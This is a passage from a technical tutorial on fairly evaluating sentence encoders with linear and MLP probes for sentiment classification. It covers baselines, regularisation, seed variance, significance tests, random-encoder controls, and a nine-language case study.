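Unlike the floor, which doesn't use the sentence, a word-count baseline shows how well a classifier can score from the words alone. The usual version is TF-IDF, which gives each word in the vocabulary a coordinate equal to its count in the sentence times the logarithm of how rare it is across sentences. A logistic regression then learns from these coordinates, using the same training sentences as the probe.

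In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) took 400 short descriptions for each of ten emotions, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger, and trained linear probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The chosen probe classified 63.6% of the held-out descriptions correctly. Guessing would score 10%, but TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts, scored 54.6%, so the model's vectors added 9 points over word counts. A probe on the model's input layer, before any layer has combined the words, scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF.

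They also trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of emotions. Distinguishing furious from grateful is close to a polarity task, and TF-IDF reached 87.5% on it while the model's vectors reached 98.0%. TF-IDF did slightly better than the vectors at distinguishing afraid from terrified, with 61.4% compared to 60.3%.

A classifier trained on TF-IDF features learns nothing about words missing from the labelled sentences. With few labels, sentence embeddings can therefore beat TF-IDF because they better capture what single words mean, rather than how words combine. A comparison with averaged word vectors, which represent single words but ignore their order, separates these two explanations, so a results table should include both TF-IDF and averaged word vectors.

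### Linear probe or MLP

An MLP probe is seldom much more accurate than a linear one at classifying sentiment. Besides GloVe, Conneau and Kiela tried both probes on averages of fastText vectors, which are also static. The MLP scored 1.7 points higher on SST-2 and 1.2 higher on CR, but 0.2 lower on MR. They saw no improvement from the MLP on the much longer vectors of skip-thought and InferSent (an encoder trained on labelled inference pairs).

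Results for language models are similar. Of the twelve classifiers tested in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a nonlinear one consistently did best on last-token vectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested five kinds of probe on 113 two-class datasets, including SST-2 and film reviews. In their standard setting, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other probe.

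Neither comparison is quite fair to the complicated classifiers, because both limited tuning. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed each probe ten hyperparameter settings. Ten values covered the full range of logistic regression's one hyperparameter, but for the MLP they drew ten settings from a grid of 225 combinations. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* allows five trials per classifier. The evidence supports logistic regression as the best probe when tuning is limited, but is less informative about how well a carefully tuned MLP could do.

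Using the same probe for every encoder can still favour some of them. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, cite a case in which moving from logistic regression to an MLP raised one encoder's results by 3.4 points and another's by 2.2. They recommend reporting results for both probes. Readers can then see whether the ranking of encoders depends on the probe.

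### Penalty, stopping point and scale

A linear probe on $k$ coordinates has $k+1$ parameters, enough to fit any labels on $k+1$ sentences if their vectors are affinely independent. Skip-thought's vectors have 4,800 coordinates and CR has about 4,000 sentences, so a linear probe could fit CR's labels perfectly even if they were random. Logistic regression has no best solution when the labels can be fitted perfectly, because once $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ classify every training sentence correctly, doubling both raises the predicted probability of every correct label and lowers the loss again.

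The standard cure is a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form, with $N$ training sentences:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid\mathbf{s}_i)+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The researcher chooses $\alpha$ on validation data. Many programs take a parameter $C$ instead, where a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. In scikit-learn, the most common library, $\alpha=1/(2CN)$, so increasing the training set from 500 to 10,000 sentences with $C$ fixed makes the penalty twenty times weaker. Anyone who plots accuracy against training size therefore has to choose $C$ again at each size.

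An L2 penalty, which penalises the squares of the classifier's weights, is a better default than the L1 penalty Radford and colleagues used, which penalises their absolute values. In Bollepally and colleagues' experiment, L1 set 63.4% of the weights to zero and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

The choice of penalty mustn't involve the test sentences. For MR and CR, Conneau and Kiela use nested cross-validation. In each of the ten rounds, they split the nine training parts again to select the penalty. The validation score of the selected setting also tends to be too high, because the setting was chosen for that score. Bollepally and colleagues used cross-validated accuracy to choose among 29 layers and nine penalties. Their best result was 65.6% in cross-validation, but 63.6% on the test set. With 800 test descriptions, the 2-point drop could be chance, but selection also tends to produce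 a drop.

Early stopping works like a penalty, because the weights start small and training ends before they grow large. SentEval checks validation accuracy after every four passes through the data and stops once it has failed to improve a few times. Ponti and colleagues combined early stopping with an L2 penalty of 0.001 and a limit of 20 passes, in batches of ten sentences. That limit allows about 9,200 updates for Italian, which has 4,588 training sentences, but only about 2,000 for Turkish, which has 1,008. The number of passes needed also depends on the encoder. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes trained at the same learning rate needed 20 passes for two embedding models and 50 for a third before the loss levelled off. A limit of 20 for all three might have made the third model look worse than it was.

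The scale of the vectors matters for the same reason. To standardise them, subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde{s}_j=\frac{s_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Rescaling the coordinates would change nothing if training were unlimited and had no penalty on the weights, since the weights could compensate. It can change a lot when there is a penalty, because a coordinate whose standard deviation is 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one whose standard deviation is 1 to have the same effect, and the squared penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large. In an MLP with hyperbolic tangent units, large inputs push the units' outputs close to −1 or 1, where training hardly changes their weights. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026), which concerns vectors for points in a network, reports that normalising substantially improved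 MLP probes for one embedding method, especially with many coordinates.

In 2019 tests, Eger and colleagues standardised the vectors from nine sentence encoders, scaled each vector to length 1, and compared results on six tasks, half of which used film and product reviews. Most encoders improved on average, and three changed rank. Because the effect varies, they suggest treating normalisation as a setting to tune for each encoder. Standardising can also hurt results by magnifying coordinates that contain only noise.

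The means and standard deviations should come from the training sentences alone, recomputed for each fold in cross-validation. The same applies to anything else fitted to the vectors, including the direction that SIF removes. *TabOmics* (2026) follows this rule for gene data and also tries the same number of settings for every set of vectors, which is worth copying.

### How many labelled sentences

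Adding training sentences improves the score by less and less. Bollepally and colleagues' probe scored 58.7% with 80 descriptions per emotion, 61.6% with 160, 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320. Plotting such a curve takes little work, and if it is still rising steeply at the end, the score reflects the shortage of labels as well as the vectors.

Test sentences determine how small a gap a study can detect. *On the data requirements of probing* uses McNemar's test, which looks only at sentences on which two probes disagree. If the first probe alone is right on $n_1$ sentences and the second alone on $n_2$, the statistic is

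$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_1-n_2)^2}{n_1+n_2},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Take 1,000 test sentences and a gap of 2 points. If the probes split their disagreements 60 to 40, $\chi^2=4$, which is just significant. If they split them 160 to 140, the gap is the same but $\chi^2$ is only 1.3. As a rule of thumb, if two probes disagree on a share $s$ of sentences and differ in accuracy by $g$, an 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about $8s/g^2$ test sentences. For $s=0.1$ and $g=0.02$ that is 2,000.

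The paper's simulations give similar magnitudes. On a task about verb tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to reliably separate BERT from averaged GloVe vectors, but 4,096 were enough. On a task about swapped words, logistic regression and a small MLP on BERT vectors remained indistinguishable even with 16,384 test sentences.

The paper also proposes a formula for the number of training sentences, based on a bound from learning theory, but this part is much weaker. For BERT against GloVe, the formula gives anything from 158,315 to 4.6 million sentences, depending on which pilot sample is used to estimate the gap. The bound depends on the number of possible probes, which the paper puts at $2^{32}\times(k+1)$. But $k+1$ weights with $2^{32}$ possible values each allow $(2^{32})^{k+1}$ combinations. With the correct count and 768 coordinates, the recommended numbers would be about 350 times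 as large and of no practical use. The simulations don't use the formula, so these problems don't affect them.

### How far the choices move a ranking

Eger and colleagues (2020) varied both the classifier and the number of training examples. They tested seven encoders: averaged word vectors, a variant that adds the coordinate-wise maximum and minimum, a random LSTM, InferSent, QuickThought, BERT with averaged tokens, and LASER, which learns from translation. For each of nine tasks, they trained logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and naive Bayes (which treats coordinates as independent) on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, which gave 24 rankings of the encoders per task. The tasks were about grammar and wording, such as sentence length and subject-verb agreement, and none was about sentiment, so the results apply to sentiment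 only by analogy.

The table shows average rank correlations, where 1 means the same ranking.

| Probe | Between its own training sizes | Lowest for any two sizes | With logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.52 | – |
| MLP | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

With seven encoders, moving the best one to fourth place and leaving the rest in order gives a correlation of 0.79. Even between logistic regression and an MLP, the shifts are large enough to change a paper's conclusion. The averages slightly overstate the problem, because Eger and colleagues counted statistically weak correlations as zero.

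Logistic regression with 10,000 examples produced the ranking that agreed best with those of the other combinations, followed by logistic regression with 20,000. For a given probe, 2,000 and 100,000 examples were the least typical sizes. This doesn't show that 100,000 examples are too many, because a size in the middle of the range has close neighbours on both sides and will resemble them, while the largest size was more than three times the next largest. Eger and colleagues also warn that stable results are not necessarily correct. The findings are stronger evidence against using 2,000 examples or naive Bayes than against using large datasets.

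Class balance also affected the rankings. When one class was five or ten times as common as the other, the rankings agreed fairly well with those from balanced classes on two tasks (correlations of 0.6 to 0.8) but typically not at all on two others.

Embedders that take an instruction add one more choice, the wording of that instruction. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, reworded the instructions for six such models on 11 datasets and found that any of the six could rank first with a suitable selection of wordings.

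### A default set-up

These results suggest the following starting point for a study of polarity:

1. Use at least two datasets from different domains, with labels for whole sentences. Report the number of neutral and tied sentences removed.
2. Keep all phrases of a sentence, and all sentences of a review, on the same side of the split. Aim for about 10,000 training sentences with equal classes and at least 2,000 test sentences.
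3. Fix any instruction to the encoder in advance, and don't name the classes in it.
4. Standardise with the training set's means and standard deviations.
5. Train a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, trying nine values of $C$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{4}$ on validation data. Train an MLP with one hidden layer as a second probe, with equally many trials for every encoder.
6. Report accuracy, and weighted F1 if the classes are unequal. Put the constant answer, TF-IDF and averaged word vectors in the same table.
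7. Run the test set once, and compare encoders on the same sentences.

The next section covers vector size and seeds, which also need to be controlled. When only a smaller dataset is available, the same steps apply, with cross-validation and wider margins of error.

A low score can still mean that the probe trained badly. These signs are easy to check:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The score equals the floor and every prediction is the same | Inputs too large, learning rate too high or penalty too strong |
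| The validation loss is still falling when training stops | Too few passes |
| The best penalty lies at the end of the range | Range too narrow |
| Training accuracy is near 100% and test accuracy is poor | Penalty too weak, or too few sentences |
| The MLP scores well below the linear probe | Poor training or overfitting |
| Multiplying all vectors by ten changes the score | No standardisation |
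| The score stays high after shuffling the training labels | An error in the code or a leak of test labels |

The MLP row works because a hyperbolic tangent is almost a straight line near zero, so an MLP with small input weights can imitate any linear probe. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses the shuffling check and a similar one that replaces the vectors with random ones. In Bollepally and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell to 10.6% with shuffled labels, which is about chance level. A score that stays identical across runs with different initial weights is another warning sign, because a probe that always gives the same answer gets the same score every time.

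## Comparing encoders fairly across random initialisations

Two probes trained on the same vectors can differ by half a point because they started from different random weights. Retraining the encoder or choosing different test sentences can change the score by more. A small lead in a results table may therefore be due to chance, and a larger one may arise because one encoder's vectors have more dimensions than the other's.

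### Where chance enters

| What varies by chance | How to measure its effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's initial weights and the order of its training data | Retrain the probe on the same stored vectors | Seconds or minutes |
| The choice of labelled training sentences | Retrain the probe on different random subsets | Seconds or minutes |
| The encoder's own training run | Train the encoder again from scratch and re-encode every sentence | Hours to weeks |
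| The choice of test sentences | Calculate it from the results | None |

Repeating only the probe is tempting because it is so cheap, but it measures only the probe's own randomness. Let $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviations that come from the probe, the encoder's training run and the test sentences. If these effects are independent, and the training sentences stay the same, the average score of $m$ probes on one encoder and one test set has variance

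$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}+\sigma_E^2+\sigma_T^2.$$

Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.8 points. A single probe's score then has a total uncertainty of 2.03 points, and averaging a hundred probes reduces it only to 1.97. The standard error calculated from those hundred scores would be $0.5/\sqrt{100}=0.05$ points, about forty times too small.

### How far scores move

In the study of retrained word vectors described earlier, Leszczynski and colleagues also compared these sources of chance directly. They varied one source at a time for linear classifiers on 400-dimensional vectors from CBOW and from matrix completion, which fits vectors to word co-occurrence statistics. The table shows the share of test predictions that changed.

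| What changed | SST-2, CBOW | SST-2, matrix completion | MR, CBOW | MR, matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's initial weights | 3.5% | 7.1% | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| The order of its training data | 9.0% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| The word vectors' training text (Wikipedia a year later) | 6.6% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 11.2% |

Shuffling the classifier's training data changed about as many predictions as retraining the word vectors on a newer Wikipedia. Accuracy changes much less, because some changed predictions correct a mistake and others introduce one. If 9% of SST-2's 1,821 test predictions change, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the number of correct predictions typically changes by about $\sqrt{164}\approx13$, or 0.7 points of accuracy.

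Most of the variation that comes from the classifier is avoidable. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty has one best solution, whatever its initial weights and data order, so a solver that runs until it converges gives the same probe every time. The deviation across repeated runs is then zero, but this doesn't mean the score is exact. An MLP probe can converge to different solutions, so it still needs several seeds.

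The encoder's share of the variation is harder to measure. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. In one test, they froze each model and trained small classifiers on its vectors to predict whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied, averaging 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. But the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the seed. Encoders with nearly the same accuracy can evidently differ a lot in which sentences they get right.

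*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives more reassuring evidence for sentiment. It compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using probes for seven properties that included sentiment. The vectors stayed similar across seeds, and the probes' scores followed much the same course during training. The models' individual answers to multiple-choice questions were less stable. Two runs of the same model typically had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and full agreement.

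Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with spikes in their training loss and unusual accuracy on other tasks. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, so a researcher who trained just one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier.

### A worked comparison

If a probe classifies a share $a$ of $n$ test sentences correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is

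$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 80% measured on 500 sentences has a standard error of 1.8 points. The same encoder and probe could easily score 78% or 82% on another 500 sentences from the same source.

Suppose we train two encoders, A and B, in five complete runs each. We train a new probe for each run and test all ten probes on the same 500 sentences.

| Encoder | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Deviation |
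|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 0.63 |
| B | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 0.53 |

A's worst run scores higher than B's best. The standard error of the two-point gap across seeds is $\sqrt{0.63^2/5+0.53^2/5}\approx0.37$ points, so a t-test on the ten scores gives $t\approx5.4$ and a p-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence that A would outperform B again with new seeds on the same 500 sentences, but it is no evidence about other sentences, because all ten runs share any quirks of this test set.

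To include the sentences, calculate for each one the share of A's runs that got it right minus the share of B's runs that did. Suppose the differences come out like this:

| Difference | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 20 | 20 | 30 | 376 | 25 | 15 | 14 |

The differences average 0.02, which is the two-point gap, and their standard deviation is 0.312. A paired t-test divides the average by its standard error:

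$$t=\frac{0.02}{0.312/\sqrt{500}}=\frac{0.02}{0.0140}\approx1.43$$

The p-value is 0.15, so the lead could well be luck. Pairing still reduces the standard error of the gap to 1.4 points. It would be about 2.5 points if each encoder had its own 500 sentences, because some test sets are harder than others.

The paired test treats the five seeds as fixed. Including variation between seeds gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1.40^2+0.37^2}\approx1.44$ points and a p-value of about 0.17. This slightly overestimates the standard error because it counts a small part of the seed noise twice. More seeds would hardly help, since they account for so little of the standard error. More test sentences would help, but with differences this variable, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap requires about 1,900 sentences in total.

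Sellam and colleagues automate the combined test with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw as many training runs as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a test set of the original size in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the encoders on this sample.
4. Repeat a thousand times. The share of differences with the wrong sign is a one-sided p-value.

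If both encoders come from the same runs, as when one uses the last token's vector from a model and the other uses the mean of its token vectors, step 1 should draw the same runs for both. Encoders trained separately need separate draws. If each run has several probes, their results should be averaged first. With only five runs, the method understates the seeds' contribution to the standard error by about a tenth, which is still far better than ignoring that contribution.

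Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs each and 60 test occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. When they resampled both, it was 0.132, so the effect that had looked clear when they resampled only the runs was compatible with chance.

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large encoder even once. They can still compare the published models, but the result applies only to those particular weights. The same training method might do better or worse in another run.

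### Encoders that nobody trains

None of these tests shows whether training the encoder was worth the trouble. For that, the natural comparison is a random encoder. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built three kinds from frozen 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, each with an output of 4,096 coordinates:

- A random projection multiplies every word vector by one random $4096\times300$ matrix $M$, whose entries are uniform between $-1/\sqrt{300}$ and $1/\sqrt{300}$. It then takes either the mean or the coordinate-wise maximum over the words, and can set negative values to zero.
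- A random LSTM reads the sentence in both directions with random weights and pools its hidden states. Apart from the pooling options, this is the architecture of InferSent before any training.
- An echo state network also reads in both directions, but with a simpler update:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=g(A\mathbf{v}_{x_t}+R\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1})$$

Here $A$ and $R$ are random matrices, and $g$ either sets negative values to zero or does nothing. The full version can also carry over part of the old state unchanged, but Wieting and Kiela left this option out. The scale of $R$ distinguishes the network. The spectral radius of $R$, its largest absolute eigenvalue, should usually be below 1 so that the influence of earlier words fades. If it is 0.8 and $g$ does nothing, the effect of a word shrinks to roughly a tenth after ten steps.

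The probe was SentEval's logistic regression in every case. The table shows accuracies, with standard deviations over five seeds in brackets.

| Encoder | Coordinates | SST-2 | MR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 300 | 80.0 (0.5) | 77.3 (0.2) | 78.6 (0.3) |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 81.8 (0.4) | 77.4 (0.4) | 79.5 (0.2) |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 81.5 (0.3) | 77.2 (0.3) | 78.7 (0.5) |
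| Echo state network | 4,096 | 83.0 (0.5) | 78.1 (0.3) | 80.0 (0.6) |
| Skip-thought, trained | 4,800 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| InferSent, trained on labelled pairs | 4,096 | 83.5 | 79.7 | 83.4 |

Wieting and Kiela found that skip-thought, after weeks of training, did no better on SST-2 than a network with random weights. It was 3.1 points ahead on CR, so training did help on product reviews. On average across all ten of their tasks, skip-thought scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, while InferSent scored 1.7 points above it. They note that the comparison is somewhat unfair to skip-thought, which used older word vectors.

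The plain average has no random weights, so its bracketed deviation of 0.5 on SST-2 must come from the probe's training alone. The echo state network has the same deviation, which suggests that drawing new encoder weights adds little variation. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences, which is a standard error of 0.9 points for an accuracy of 83% on 1,821 sentences. The trained encoders have no deviation because each is a single model.

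Tuning may explain part of the echo state network's lead over the other random encoders. There were 128 combinations of its settings to try, not counting the type of pooling, far more than for the others, and Wieting and Kiela think this is probably the main reason it did better. But when they chose one setting for all the classification tasks instead of tuning for each, it still scored 83.0% on SST-2, while the random projection fell to 80.6%.

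These encoders combine words randomly, but the word vectors themselves are pretrained. When Wieting and Kiela also replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, the best SST-2 score for the projection and the LSTM fell by 9.3 points. Switching from the plain average to the echo state network gains only 3.0 points. Most of the information the probe used therefore came from the word vectors, which fits the earlier finding that averages of good word vectors do well.

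A random encoder used as a baseline also needs reasonable initial weights. Drawing the LSTM's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, much larger than usual, cut its SST-2 score from 81.5% to 71.9%, probably because large weights push the gates fully open or shut. Any trained encoder would look impressive next to that baseline. The random projection was much less sensitive, scoring between 81.0% and 81.9% under six ways of drawing its weights.

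### Why larger vectors help a linear probe

The random encoders had nearly fourteen times as many coordinates as the plain average, and size alone can raise a score. The usual explanation is a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. Take $N$ points in $k$ dimensions with no special alignment and label each one positive or negative. Of the $2^N$ possible labellings, the share that one flat boundary can separate is

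$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

As noted in the previous section, a probe on $k$ coordinates can fit any labelling of $N$ sentences as long as $N\le k+1$. The share of possible labellings it can fit falls to exactly one half at $N=2(k+1)$ and is close to zero well beyond that. The halfway point is 602 sentences with 300 coordinates and 9,602 with 4,800, about the size of an MR training set.

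The toy example from the first section has four points and two coordinates, so the formula gives $7/8$, and a linear probe can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. The polarity of "good", "not bad", "not good" and "bad" is one of the other two. Adding a third coordinate equal to $x_1x_2$ makes all 16 separable, and in this example that coordinate is the polarity itself. A random nonlinear encoder adds thousands of arbitrary combinations of the coordinates instead of the exact one required, but with enough of them a linear probe can often approximate it.

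Cover's theorem is about fitting the training sentences, so it can't guarantee better accuracy on new ones. It also gives no reason to expect a benefit from extra coordinates that are merely linear combinations of the old ones. If the encoder averages the words and leaves negative values alone, the random projection just multiplies the average $\mathbf{s}$ by $M$, and

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(M\mathbf{s})=(M^\top\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{s}.$$

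Every linear probe on the 4,096 numbers then has an exact equivalent on the original 300. The points all lie in a 300-dimensional subspace, so they are not in general position. Any gain in what the probe can express has to come from taking the maximum or from setting negative values to zero. Taking the maximum could plausibly help with sentiment because it keeps the most extreme word in each random direction, whereas an average dilutes "dreadful" with every other word in the sentence.

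Extra coordinates can also lower accuracy. When Wieting and Kiela projected the trained encoders' vectors to 24,576 coordinates, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 82.9% to 80.6% for skip-thought and from 83.5% to 82.4% for InferSent. A linear projection to a larger space loses no information, so if theirs was purely linear, the probe must have trained less well on the larger vectors.

Averages of random word vectors, which contain no information about meaning, show the effect of size most clearly. They scored at most 62.4% on SST-2 with 300 dimensions but reached 76.0% with 4,096. With more dimensions the random vectors overlap less, so the probe gets closer to a classifier with a separate weight for each word.

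### Matching everything else

Eger and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained larger word2vec vectors on Wikipedia and averaged them. Scores across six tasks rose with size, quickly at first and then more slowly. At equal size, Sent2Vec and the Universal Sentence Encoder had little or no advantage over these averages. They recommend comparing encoders only at equal or at least similar sizes.

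The best way to compare encoders fairly is to train them all to produce embeddings of the same size. When that isn't possible, a researcher can enlarge the smaller baseline's embeddings with a nonlinear random projection, or shrink the larger ones by keeping only their main directions of variation, estimated from the training sentences. Each method affects the score differently, so it makes sense to report the original sizes too.

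Encoders must also be compared using the same word vectors. InferSent scored 84.3% on SST-2 with fastText vectors and 83.5% with GloVe, though the two versions came from separate training runs. If one encoder uses newer word vectors than another, we can't conclude from a higher score that it combines words better. The probe and its standardisation should follow the same rules for every encoder, as the previous section explained.

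Even the way software batches sentences can affect an encoder's accuracy. SentEval sorts sentences by length and encodes them in batches, and programs usually pad the shorter sentences in a batch with zeros. The original InferSent code included these zeros when it took the maximum, which turned negative values into zeros for some sentences. In MR, this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those were positive, so a classifier could use the zeros to predict the label. When Wieting and Kiela stopped sorting the sentences, InferSent's accuracy on MR fell from 81.6% to 79.9%. This 1.7-point drop is larger than trained skip-thought's 1.3-point lead over the echo state network.

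### Untrained baselines in recent probing work

Random encoders have become a common control for large pre-trained models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a linear probe can extract it from the frozen model, and "emergent" from pre-training only if the trained model also beats one with the same architecture and random weights. The paper applies this distinction to who did what to whom in a sentence, but it works equally well for polarity.

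*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a study in which a brain scanner and a careless analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Run the same probe on the trained model and on $B$ random versions of it. If $T$ is the trained model's score and $T_b$ the score of random version $b$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

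With 20 random versions the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Randomising a network takes no training, so even 100 versions are practical for a model the size of BERT.

One experiment tested sentiment by averaging BERT's token vectors at each layer for 1,000 IMDb texts and training linear probes on the averages with tenfold cross-validation. It repeated this for 100 randomly initialised versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random models. Random networks do well because they still assign each word its own vector, so the probe can learn from the labels which words are positive.

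Pre-training may still help with sentiment, even if a probe trained on so few examples doesn't show it. Each probe had 769 parameters and only about 900 training texts, so it could probably have fitted almost any labels. By Cover's formula, the chance of fitting random labels falls to one half only at 1,538 texts. On SST-2, which has far more training examples, Gao and colleagues reported 84.4% for averaged BERT vectors, compared with 76.0% for the best of Wieting and Kiela's fully random encoders. Those encoders differ from a random BERT, but a gap of more than eight points suggests that the small sample hid a real difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports that the later layers tended to outperform the random models.

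What a random baseline can show depends on which part of it is random:

| What is random | What a score above the baseline shows |
|---|---|
| The training labels | The vectors contain some information about polarity |
| The whole network, including its word vectors | Pre-training added something to a record of which words occur |
| Only the weights that combine the words | Training added something to the word vectors |

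In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fit each probe 100 times, usually on different random sets of 1,600 sentences, and compare the accuracies with those of 100 probes fitted to shuffled labels. They count a probe as successful only if its accuracy is at least 5 points higher and the difference is significant by a t-test. The 5-point margin is probably the harder condition to meet, because the random sets overlap heavily, so the 100 scores are not independent, and with that many runs even a trivial difference can be significant.

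Randomising only the weights that combine word vectors comes closest to Wieting and Kiela's design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example where probes predict places' locations from their names. Before the first layer, the trained word vectors explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layer, the difference was highly significant. A similar experiment on polarity would show how much a modern encoder adds to its own word vectors.

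### Checklist

1. Write down what each seed changes: the probe, the encoder's training run, or both.
2. Run linear probes until they converge. Train MLP probes with at least five seeds per encoder and average them.
3. Train each encoder at least five times if the budget allows. Otherwise limit the conclusion to the published weights.
4. Report the mean, the deviation across encoder runs and the number of test sentences. Don't discard bad runs without saying so.
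5. Compare encoders with a paired test. With several runs, resample both runs and sentences.
6. Match vector sizes, word vectors and the amount of tuning. Check that scores stay the same when the sentences are encoded one at a time.
7. Include a random encoder with the same architecture, size and word vectors, and with weights on a normal scale. Draw it at least 20 times if you want a p-value.

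## A worked case: nine languages and five models

Nearly all the results so far are for English. In 2017, Ponti and colleagues compared four unsupervised encoders and one supervised network in nine languages to find out which encoder best preserves polarity and whether the answer depends on a language's grammar. They published enough detail for readers to check many of their conclusions, and several are weaker than they look.

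### The design

The researchers trained four encoders on each language's Wikipedia: summed skip-gram vectors, the PV-DBOW form of Paragraph Vector, FastSent and the sequential denoising autoencoder (SDAE). Of these, only the SDAE is sensitive to word order, and only FastSent learns from the order of sentences in a text. They then trained an MLP probe with 60 hidden units on the frozen vectors, repeating the training several times from different initial weights.

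The fifth model is a bidirectional LSTM (bi-LSTM), which reads each sentence in both directions and learns directly from the sentiment labels. Ponti and colleagues intended it as an upper bound and, for a fair comparison, initialized it with the same skip-gram word vectors. Its lead over summed skip-gram therefore comes from both using word order and training a whole network on labels.

Eight of the nine datasets come from the shared task SemEval-2016 Task 5 (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2016). Research groups in several countries labelled the opinions in customer reviews by the same general scheme. The Italian data come from a different shared task.

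| Language | Texts | Wikipedia sentences (millions) | Training sentences | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Hotel reviews | 3.4 | 4,570 | 1,163 |
| Chinese | Phone and camera reviews | 8.1 | 2,593 | 1,011 |
| Dutch | Restaurant and phone reviews | 11.9 | 2,169 | 683 |
| English | Restaurant and laptop reviews | 30.0 | 3,584 | 1,102 |
| French | Restaurant reviews | 26.0 | 1,410 | 534 |
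| Italian | Tweets | 15.3 | 4,588 | 512 |
| Russian | Restaurant reviews | 16.7 | 2,555 | 835 |
| Spanish | Restaurant reviews | 22.3 | 1,553 | 646 |
| Turkish | Restaurant reviews | 3.6 | 1,008 | 121 |

Language, subject matter and amount of data vary together here, so it is hard to attribute a difference in scores to any one of them.

### The scores

The table gives weighted F1, multiplied by 100. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over restarts of the probe.

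| Language | Summed skip-gram | FastSent | PV-DBOW | SDAE | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.76 (1.78) | 53.85 (2.50) | 76.76 (4.42) | 72.13 (5.44) | 86.56 |
| Chinese | 56.17 (2.93) | 52.46 (1.95) | 52.58 (2.80) | 66.26 (3.61) | 78.55 |
| Dutch | 79.04 (1.05) | 76.06 (1.20) | 56.04 (0.00) | 70.06 (3.65) | 82.66 |
| English | 76.31 (4.96) | 73.57 (0.71) | 68.89 (1.49) | 65.33 (4.39) | 78.65 |
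| French | 74.00 (0.43) | 65.52 (1.82) | 65.07 (8.23) | 53.80 (8.63) | 78.80 |
| Italian | 67.63 (5.52) | 66.63 (1.63) | 65.24 (3.20) | 57.62 (8.92) | 65.88 |
| Russian | 66.61 (0.89) | 64.05 (0.74) | 63.42 (1.43) | 69.96 (2.07) | 80.39 |
| Spanish | 80.19 (4.96) | 74.50 (6.07) | 65.65 (3.17) | 74.03 (0.81) | 85.08 |
| Turkish | 73.22 (0.84) | 65.19 (1.66) | 58.74 (0.00) | 63.10 (2.69) | 68.49 |

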